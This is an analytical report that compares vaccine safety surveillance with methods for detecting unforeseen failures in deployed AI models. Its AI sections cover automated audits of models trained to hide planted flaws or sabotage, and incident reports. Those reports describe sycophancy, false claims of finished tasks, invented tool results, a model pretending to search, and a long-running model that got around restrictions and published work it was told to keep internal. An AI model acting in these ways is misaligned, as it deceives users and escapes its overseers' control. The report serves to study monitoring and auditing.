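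The weak point is *m*, because the Poisson version treats the expected rate as known without error, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, and old records can give a badly wrong rate. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. They traced this to a strong trend in recorded seizures, probably because health plans had got better at collecting data.

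The COVID-19 analysis avoided the problem by using a same-day comparison group. Klein and colleagues estimated rate ratios by Poisson regression, rather than using the formula above, and compared p-values with the fixed limit of 0.48%. Like the formula, this method commits the analysts to a limit before the first look.

### Searching a tree of diagnoses

VSD researchers used the *tree-based scan statistic* for their open search. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes that form a tree, from 21 broad categories, such as diseases of the muscles and skeleton, down to specific conditions. The method counts cases on each branch as well as under each code, so related diagnoses can stand out together even when no single one does.

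In *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses*, Yih, Daley and colleagues (2023) followed people for 56 days after a booster. Without choosing an illness or risk period in advance, they compared every window of 2 to 28 days (1,134 windows) with the rest of the follow-up for each branch of the diagnosis tree. To account for so many comparisons, they used simulation to estimate how strong a cluster the search would find by chance. They accepted a cluster only if its p-value was 1% or less.

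The shop employee who reads random conversations cannot make such a correction. The correction is severe, though. After the Pfizer booster, 8 of 20 cases of acute *myocarditis*, an inflammation of the heart muscle, fell on days 3 and 4. If someone had picked that diagnosis and those two days beforehand, the probability of such a cluster by chance would have been roughly 1 in 4 million. After the correction, the p-value was 1.6%, which was above the limit.

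*A broad assessment of COVID-19 vaccine safety using tree-based data-mining* (2023) covers the original doses, which 4.1 million people received from Pfizer, 2.6 million from Moderna and 0.4 million from Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine. *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) covers the updated boosters of autumn 2022 and more than 60,000 possible adverse events. The main clusters from the three studies had quite different explanations.

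| Cluster | Doses | How the researchers explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, muscle pain, headache | Original Pfizer and Moderna | Common vaccine reactions |
| Myocarditis or pericarditis | Original Pfizer, mostly second dose | A side effect, already known by then |
| COVID-19, pneumonia and respiratory failure in the first three weeks | Original Pfizer and Moderna, first dose | The vaccine protected people only later, so early cases stood out |
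| Difficulty walking, muscle weakness | Original Janssen | Practices at one health plan |
| Hives and rash on days 10 to 15 | First Moderna booster | A delayed reaction that doctors had already described |
| Influenza, cough and COVID-19 after five weeks or more | Updated Pfizer booster | The winter virus season |

Hives were not on the fixed list, so the open search covered an outcome that the weekly tests left out. But half the rows concern something other than a side effect, which people learned only by investigating. None of the clusters was the first warning of a serious harm. The scans also cover only hospital and emergency diagnoses, have less power than a test aimed at one illness, and can miss harms that are spread over many weeks or many branches.

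### Clotting with low platelets

In March 2021, doctors in Europe described patients who, after receiving AstraZeneca's vaccine, had both blood clots and very few platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. CDC later named the combination *thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (TTS). The US did not use AstraZeneca's vaccine, but on 27 February its regulator had authorised Janssen's, which also uses a harmless adenovirus as the carrier.

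The VSD's original list did not include TTS, but it did include several kinds of clot and, separately, a low platelet count due to an immune reaction. A patient with both would have added one case to each of two ordinary-looking totals, while a doctor treating that patient would have seen at once that the combination was strange. Markowitz and colleagues also note that one person in Janssen's trials had developed a clot in a vein of the brain together with low platelets. That single case gave little reason to expect a syndrome that doctors had barely described.

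In the United States, the first warning came through VAERS, the national system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. On 12 April 2021, VaST, an independent group of vaccine experts set up by CDC, reviewed six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, all in women under 50, after 5.9 million Janssen doses. CDC and the FDA recommended a pause the next day, then lifted it on 23 April and added a warning. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes the six cases and points to similar ones in Europe.

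The six cases were a small part of the total. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* counts 54 cases among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021, 39 of whom had received their dose before the pause. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports 60 confirmed cases and 9 deaths after a first dose by June 2022, among over 17 million recipients.

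The VSD's weekly tests had little chance of detecting the clotting cases that followed Janssen vaccination. Markowitz and colleagues give a reporting rate of 3.83 cases per million Janssen doses, which implies about one or two cases among the VSD's 0.4 million Janssen recipients. The tree-based search used the same records and found no clotting cluster either. VAERS covered the whole country, and its reviewers could take six well-documented cases seriously without waiting for a statistical test.

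The fixed analysis became useful afterwards, when the researchers added TTS and clots in the brain's veins to the list, bringing it to 23 outcomes. They found no signal for either after the mRNA vaccines. If those vaccines had caused TTS as often as Janssen's did, 11.8 million doses would have led to about 45 cases. This reassuring evidence mattered because doctors needed to know whether they had a safer alternative. CDC's advisers came to prefer the mRNA vaccines, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted Janssen's mostly to people who could not or would not take another vaccine.

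Spontaneous reporting worked much less evenly elsewhere. *Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events* gives TTS reporting rates ranging from 0.2 per million doses in Asian countries to 17.6 in Nordic ones. Some of that gap may be biological, but many poorer countries also lacked the means to diagnose the syndrome, and there was no clear definition of it early on.

### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

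Myocarditis was probably on the VSD's list from the start, though Klein's slides contradict each other. One slide lists it among the outcomes "added due to emerging concerns", along with the two clotting conditions. Another shows the list growing from 21 outcomes to 23, with only the clotting conditions named as additions. The second must be more accurate, since three additions would have made 24. For myocarditis, the researchers revised the diagnosis codes and added age groups.

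The first warning came from Israel, which vaccinated its population unusually early. Its health ministry began active surveillance for myocarditis in February 2021 after some early reports, according to *The benefit of vaccination against COVID-19 outweighs the potential risk of myocarditis*. *Real-time pharmacovigilance and cardiac risk communication during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign* reports that about two months into the global campaign, the ministry alerted CDC and EMA to a large number of cases in young people. The ministry ultimately counted 136 cases among 5.1 million fully vaccinated people. *Myocarditis After COVID-19 Vaccination* puts the rate after the second dose at 5.3 times the rate before the pandemic, with most cases mild.

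In April, VaST reviewed the Israeli figures together with cases from VAERS and the US military, whose doctors were among the first to notice more myocarditis than expected in young men. On 17 May the group looked at several American systems, including the VSD, and found no statistical signal in any of them. But the patients were similar across systems, mostly young men who fell ill within a week of their second dose, and VaST advised telling doctors about the possible side effect. By 11 June, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis after about 296 million mRNA doses, according to *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?*.

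The VSD's weekly test raised a signal only in August, about six months after Israel's warning, with 138 cases in the risk period and a rate ratio of 1.72. One reason for the delay is that American health plans vaccinated older people first, and 12- to 15-year-olds became eligible only in May. Another is that the main test combined all ages and the first three weeks after vaccination. The VSD's later figures for the first week after a second Pfizer dose show how much this pooling mattered.

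| Age | Cases per million doses, male | Cases per million doses, female |
|---|---|---|
| 12–17 | 146 | 19 |
| 18–29 | 81 | 5 |
| 30–39 | 15 | 7 |

An average can hide such a risk. Suppose 100 people of all ages develop myocarditis in the comparison period and 120 in the risk period. A simple test gives a p-value of about 10%, which is far from a signal. But if all 20 extra cases are in young men, who went from 10 cases to 30, the p-value for them alone is about 0.1%, well below the limit. Li's pooled monitor failed for much the same reason. A shop that lists refund errors as a metric could likewise miss a serious problem among customers who write in Polish.

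Once myocarditis was suspected, the researchers looked at age separately. Up to June 2021, the overall test found no signal, but people aged 12 to 39 had a raised rate of myocarditis, especially in the first week after vaccination. The researchers chose this subgroup late, but they based the choice on reports from Israel, the military and VAERS, which were largely separate from the VSD's own data. Some VSD patients may also have appeared in VAERS reports, but the subgroup result was still much better evidence than another count of the original reports would have been. The August signal also met a rule that the researchers had fixed before the suspicion arose.

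Researchers could also use the VSD to answer questions that they couldn't answer from spontaneous reports. They checked medical charts and verified 79 of 95 possible cases that occurred within a week of vaccination in people aged 18 to 39. They estimated a modestly higher risk after Moderna than after Pfizer, and found no signal in children aged 5 to 11. CDC's advisers used estimated rates from the monitoring systems to weigh benefits against risks by age and sex, and concluded that vaccination was still worthwhile for every group they had recommended it for.

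### How far the two cases generalise

Both alarms came from people reporting what they had seen, not from the tree-based scan, the most systematic open search of the three. The scan detected myocarditis after the second Pfizer dose without anyone specifying the illness in advance, but that study was published in 2023. In AI monitoring, the closest equivalent to those early reports would be user complaints and a reviewer who notices that several are odd in the same way, rather than an algorithm that looks for clusters.

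Guillain–Barré syndrome after Janssen's vaccine followed a similar course. It was on the list from the beginning, yet the clearest early evidence came from the 80 VAERS reports that VaST reviewed in June 2021. The FDA added a warning on 12 July. In data up to November, the VSD's main comparison still gave no signal. The estimated ratio was 6, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 148. A supplementary comparison with unvaccinated people gave a ratio of 10.6 (interval 5 to 20). This comparison is more open to bias, but it would have been a mistake to ignore it because it wasn't the main test.

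The cases here don't establish that reports usually come first. People remember them because the harms were real and were caught, so the cases can't show how often both methods miss a harm. The fixed tests can also detect a possible harm on their own. Klein's timeline includes a VSD signal in late 2022 for strokes in people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated booster, though such a signal still needs confirmation.

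The vaccines also received unusually close attention. Hundreds of millions of people were vaccinated within months, emergency authorisation imposed specific reporting duties, and VaST met 73 times, at first every week or two. A doctor who saw an unusual clot in April 2021 had probably read about earlier cases. Few AI products have users that alert or an outside group that meets that often. Klein says that even in this campaign, the researchers had further comparisons ready but rarely had time to examine them.

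## Tests of methods that look for unknown failures in AI systems

The first warnings about the COVID-19 vaccines came from doctors who noticed and reported something odd. Most chatbot users never report a fault, but many show in the conversation that they are annoyed or upset. Unlike drug regulators, AI developers can also rerun last month's conversations with a new model, or build a faulty model on purpose to see whether an inspector finds the fault.

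### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI search in which reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. The models find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain it, without being told which faults to look for. They then group their findings to identify recurring problems.

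In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user wrote back that all the data was gone. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, which it could not do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each question was harmless by itself, so a check of single replies would probably have missed the problem.

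Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is therefore more efficient than reading at random, but we can't tell from this ratio what share of all violations the search finds. Suppose the mood worsens in 20% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, there would be 400 violations in the first group and 800 in the second. Judges who read only the first group would miss two thirds of the violations, even if they never made a mistake.

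Many of the missed violations would leave the user satisfied. A shop customer who believes a false confirmation says thank you and leaves. A flattering assistant, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, may even improve the user's mood. In one example from Sheahan, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the pleas in the message made the user seem distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

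The quality of the judge also matters. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, both at catching real problems and at matching the experts' severity ratings. All three are now old models, so current ones probably do better. The judges also rediscovered differences that users had complained about, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o. That is reassuring, but it's weaker evidence than finding a problem nobody knew about.

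### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A mood-based search can start only after users have encountered the failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to find failures before release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted instances of 20 known kinds. After release, the researchers checked their forecasts by having the same graders count the same behaviours in real use.

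The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, and they supplied the real rates for that model. The data leave out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
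|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning suggests is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the second row, the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which is impressive. In the third and fifth rows, it predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

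OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The GPT-5.4 rates in Williams and colleagues' appendix give about the same median. But assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

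Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change a lot. Of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight. This comparison slightly favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the behaviours that changed most, and nobody knows before release which those will be.

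The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among large changes in disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. Three of its six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content in that test. With small changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the usual test got 16. Only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4. The other nine concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the researchers made their predictions after the fact.

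### Which forecasts came first

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers registered only the first set, on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation.

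The plan named two main comparisons. The table gives the p-value for the claim that the simulation was more accurate than each rival.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against OpenAI's usual test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

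The only forecasts that the team committed to before release were not significantly better than either rival. Williams and colleagues warn against treating even the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They disclosed and dated every change, which is much more than readers got from most of the trials that Goldacre's team checked. A clean test would apply the improved simulation to a later model without changing the forecasts afterward.

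### The one new behaviour

The last row of the table of rates shows *calculator hacking*, in which the model does a sum by typing it into its browser tool and then behaves as though it had searched the web. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT releases. Their automated audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release. They call this "limited positive evidence", which seems right, because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

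The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for the same behaviour, with a forecast rate 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. When they simulated GPT-5.4 using its own conversations, so that the users' messages matched, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. A failure that depends on how a model uses its tools may therefore be hard to find in a simulation whose tools work differently.

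For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behaviour that occurred at that rate would appear an average of 20 times in their sample of 700,000 replies, and they would have a 99.5% chance of seeing it at least ten times. They chose 99.5% by dividing a 5% risk of error among up to ten new behaviours, as in a Bonferroni correction. Their audit of live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. But the calculation assumes that the audit recognises every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does.

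According to OpenAI, the method can measure only behaviours that occur in at least 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the samples from each earlier model would contain about one case on average, and could easily contain none.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so developers want tests that look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues showed conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. The copies labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, against 5.4% of real ones. Some of those real users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. For conventional tests, the copies labelled at least 98.9% as tests.

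The conventional tests included mathematics competition problems and standard coding tasks, which are easy to recognise. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers looked for signs in the model's reasoning that it was considering how someone would judge or oversee its work. They found such reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 0.8% to 76% of conventional tests, depending on the test.

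Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do that for real could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. In a trial on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A third model, shown a real and a simulated ending side by side, at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

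Outsiders have no access to live conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such estimates to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check a developer's claim that an update had halved a failure rate.

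### Grouping conversations by topic

Both OpenAI methods use a model to judge whether something went wrong. Anthropic's older method, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), leaves that judgement to people and only sorts the conversations for them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and uses these to group the summaries. A model names the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy that analysts can browse without reading anyone's conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

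Anthropic used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" when it launched new features and before major world events. Analysts also found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. The requests looked suspicious only as a group.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. But sorting chats by topic can still miss failures. If the shop grouped its conversations by what the customer wanted, false confirmations about refunds and addresses would land in separate groups, and neither group would look strange.

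Clio also discards small groups, since a group of three people might reveal who they are. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, a failure in a run of 100,000 conversations would appear in the output only if at least 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000, contained it and were placed in the same group. Calculator hacking, at GPT-5.4's rate of 35 per 100,000 replies, would probably be too rare. A lower minimum would let analysts find rarer failures, but at a greater risk to users' privacy.

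Newer systems select or group conversations by suspected fault. Sheahan's judges group their diagnoses, and OpenAI has described LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining. Classifiers learn from examples, so such a system is probably better at finding more cases of a known failure than the first case of a new one.

### Audits with a known answer

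Researchers can't count the failures that a search of live conversations missed, because they don't know how many there were. They instead test search methods with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a particular flaw and ask auditors who don't know the flaw to find it. In a 2025 game, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. A team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer, so researchers have since replaced the human auditors with AI agents.

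Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models in parallel. A second agent had the harder task of finding the root cause of a model's flaw. According to Tao Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment*, it succeeded in 10–13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of several investigations.

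In a much larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a bias towards Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one open model. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. It succeeded in 58% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied fragments of text for the tested model to continue.

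These averages combine very different detection rates for different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, ten more runs would have only about a 48% chance of finding the bias at least once. Extra tools sometimes made detection worse. When the agent could read reports from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, because it followed up the reports and explored less on its own. With the same reports, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

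In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor received reports on these three models and two benign ones, and had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The auditor worked with an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, and classified all five models correctly.

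The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged nearly all the conversations containing sabotage, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many with milder faults. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging had similarly hidden the myocarditis risk to young men.

### Misses and false alarms

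These experiments provide very different evidence about how often a search fails.

| Method | Evidence on missed failures | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mood-based search | Problems caught in a set of labelled conversations | Wrong flags in the same set |
| Deployment simulation | One known behaviour, found in retrospect | Nothing new flagged for GPT-5.4 |
| *AuditBench* | 64.5% of runs failed with ordinary chat, 42% with the best tool | Wrong guesses carried no penalty |
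| Anthropic's blind audit | No saboteur missed with a human auditor, two of three missed without | Neither of two benign models accused |

The last column is the weaker one. In *AuditBench*, the agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. A team that worked this way might investigate nine imaginary problems for each real one. The blind audit did test for false alarms, but on only two models. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both.

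Sheahan's test set contains both good and bad conversations, but problems are more common in it than in real use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half the conversations contain a violation, 94% of the judge's flags will be correct, but that falls to under 2% if only 1 in 1,000 contains one, as might be the case in live use.

An auditor can always catch more faults by flagging more items. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code and scientific data, reports that repeating an audit caught more faults, with roughly the same number of false alarms for each additional fault. It concludes that a detection rate means little in other settings without the matching false-alarm rate. By that standard, the result that Anthropic's agent found 7 of 10 behaviours is hard to interpret.

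### Planted flaws and real surprises

Researchers have to think of a flaw before they can plant it, whereas calculator hacking arose without anyone intending it. They also plant flaws through short, concentrated training, which may leave traces that make the flaws easier to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success rate varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

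*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method used to train a harmless quirk into a model, such as a fixation on submarines, affects how easily the quirk can be detected. The researchers trained 61 small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity. The results varied widely between training methods, and quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise.

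This suggests that audits of planted flaws are too optimistic, but later results are mixed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that one of the tools worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. They also planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. The audits revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about sex bias in models with better conversational ability. A more realistic model can be easier or harder to audit, depending on the flaw.

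Auditors looking for planted flaws also get help that nobody has with a live system. The agent in *AuditBench* knew that each model had a planted behaviour to find. Wang and colleagues started their auditor with ten of the model's answers to questions where the bias could appear. Their auditor did best with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The shop's assistant never writes that it has skipped a refund, and the employee who reads its conversations doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

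## Incidents that AI developers' metrics missed or caught

Apart from experiments with planted flaws, the best evidence on how well monitoring works comes from developers' own incident reports. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published several reports detailed enough for readers to compare what the company was checking with what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of honest advice *sycophancy*.

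OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update passed. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

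The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

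This failure was diagnosed three days after release, which is fast by the standards of drug or vaccine surveillance, but it was common and easy for any user to recognise. The same weekend of monitoring would probably have missed a failure that affected a few conversations in 100,000.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together caused the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. People often reward agreement, and the new signal weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

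The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing this because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to score well on a test that measures approval. Adding more users to the test would not have fixed this, and could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only testers' qualitative concerns and A/B results look good. This rule would have helped in April. Outsiders would find it hard to check, though, because someone at OpenAI still decides how serious the concerns must be to block a release.

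### Foreseen but unmeasured

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had become a release check. The update was an unanticipated failure only in the sense that no metric was designed to detect sycophancy.

A failure that a developer foresees but doesn't measure needs a different remedy from an *unforeseen* failure, which nobody at the developer has thought of. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have prepared for it without open search. Someone needed to go through the behaviours that the Model Spec discourages and ask which metric would register each one and who would act on the result. OpenAI could then have written tests before April for any behaviours that had no metric.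 This exercise doesn't help with unforeseen failures. For those, a developer depends on people or software that look through real use, and on releasing the model to few enough users that the first cases do little damage.

Staff at a large developer discuss many risks, and they can't build a good test for every one. In hindsight, whichever risk materialises will look obvious if somebody once mentioned it in a meeting. The case against OpenAI is stronger, because the company had already published its objection to sycophancy in the Model Spec.

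### A long-running model inside OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes failures it calls "novel" in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited, monitored access to the model, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour that followed.

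In one case, the model was working on a benchmark and found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only to Slack, but it also published the work on a public code-hosting site, as the benchmark's rules asked participants to do. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. Both times, it worked around technical restrictions that earlier models would have accepted.

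OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time. A model that works for hours or days can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something no user would approve. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm.

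OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

The replay is a reasonable check on the repair but weak evidence about future failures, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around incidents of this kind. The weeks of use since then provide new data. But the monitor helps determine which misbehaviour people hear about, so a lack of alerts can mean either that it works or that it misses misbehaviour.

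The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but complained that the company didn't explain why the old system caught the behaviour only after the fact. OpenAI's point about single actions partly answers this. His second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that although the new monitor should catch more of what OpenAI has already seen, the company wrote little about how it would catch behaviour that nobody there has anticipated.

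Mowshowitz also disputes that these failures were unexpected. Writers on AI safety have predicted for years that a system set on finishing a task would treat restrictions as obstacles. If he is right, the failures were closer to sycophancy than OpenAI's word "novel" suggests. But testers can't work out from such a general prediction which task, tool or instruction to try, and OpenAI's tests were too short to give this model the opportunity to fail in this way. OpenAI also doesn't give a date for the first failure, so readers can't work out how long detection took.

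### Degraded answers that looked like noise

A developer can also measure the right thing but not sensitively enough to detect a problem. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble at first looked like normal variation. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer responses too often.

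Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the start of the first fault to 5 August. On 12 September, the company announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes and put mitigations in place. The announcement came more than five weeks after the first fault began, compared with three days for GPT-4o.

Anthropic did run quality benchmarks in that period. They missed the decline partly because, at first, so few requests were affected. The misrouting touched 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Suppose that a correctly routed request succeeds 80% of the time and a misrouted one 60%. With 0.8% misrouted, average success falls by 0.16 percentage points. To detect such a drop with 80% power, in a single test at the 5% level against a known baseline, Anthropic would have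 needed about

6.18 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0016² ≈ 390,000

test questions. With 16% misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points and about 1,000 questions are enough.

The problem was easier for some users to notice than it was to detect in the average, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server and the bad answers were concentrated among those users. Their complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

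Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began running quality checks continuously on the live service. The live checks matter because even a large benchmark can't detect misrouting if it reaches only correctly configured servers. The company also wanted better tools for tracing user complaints to their causes.

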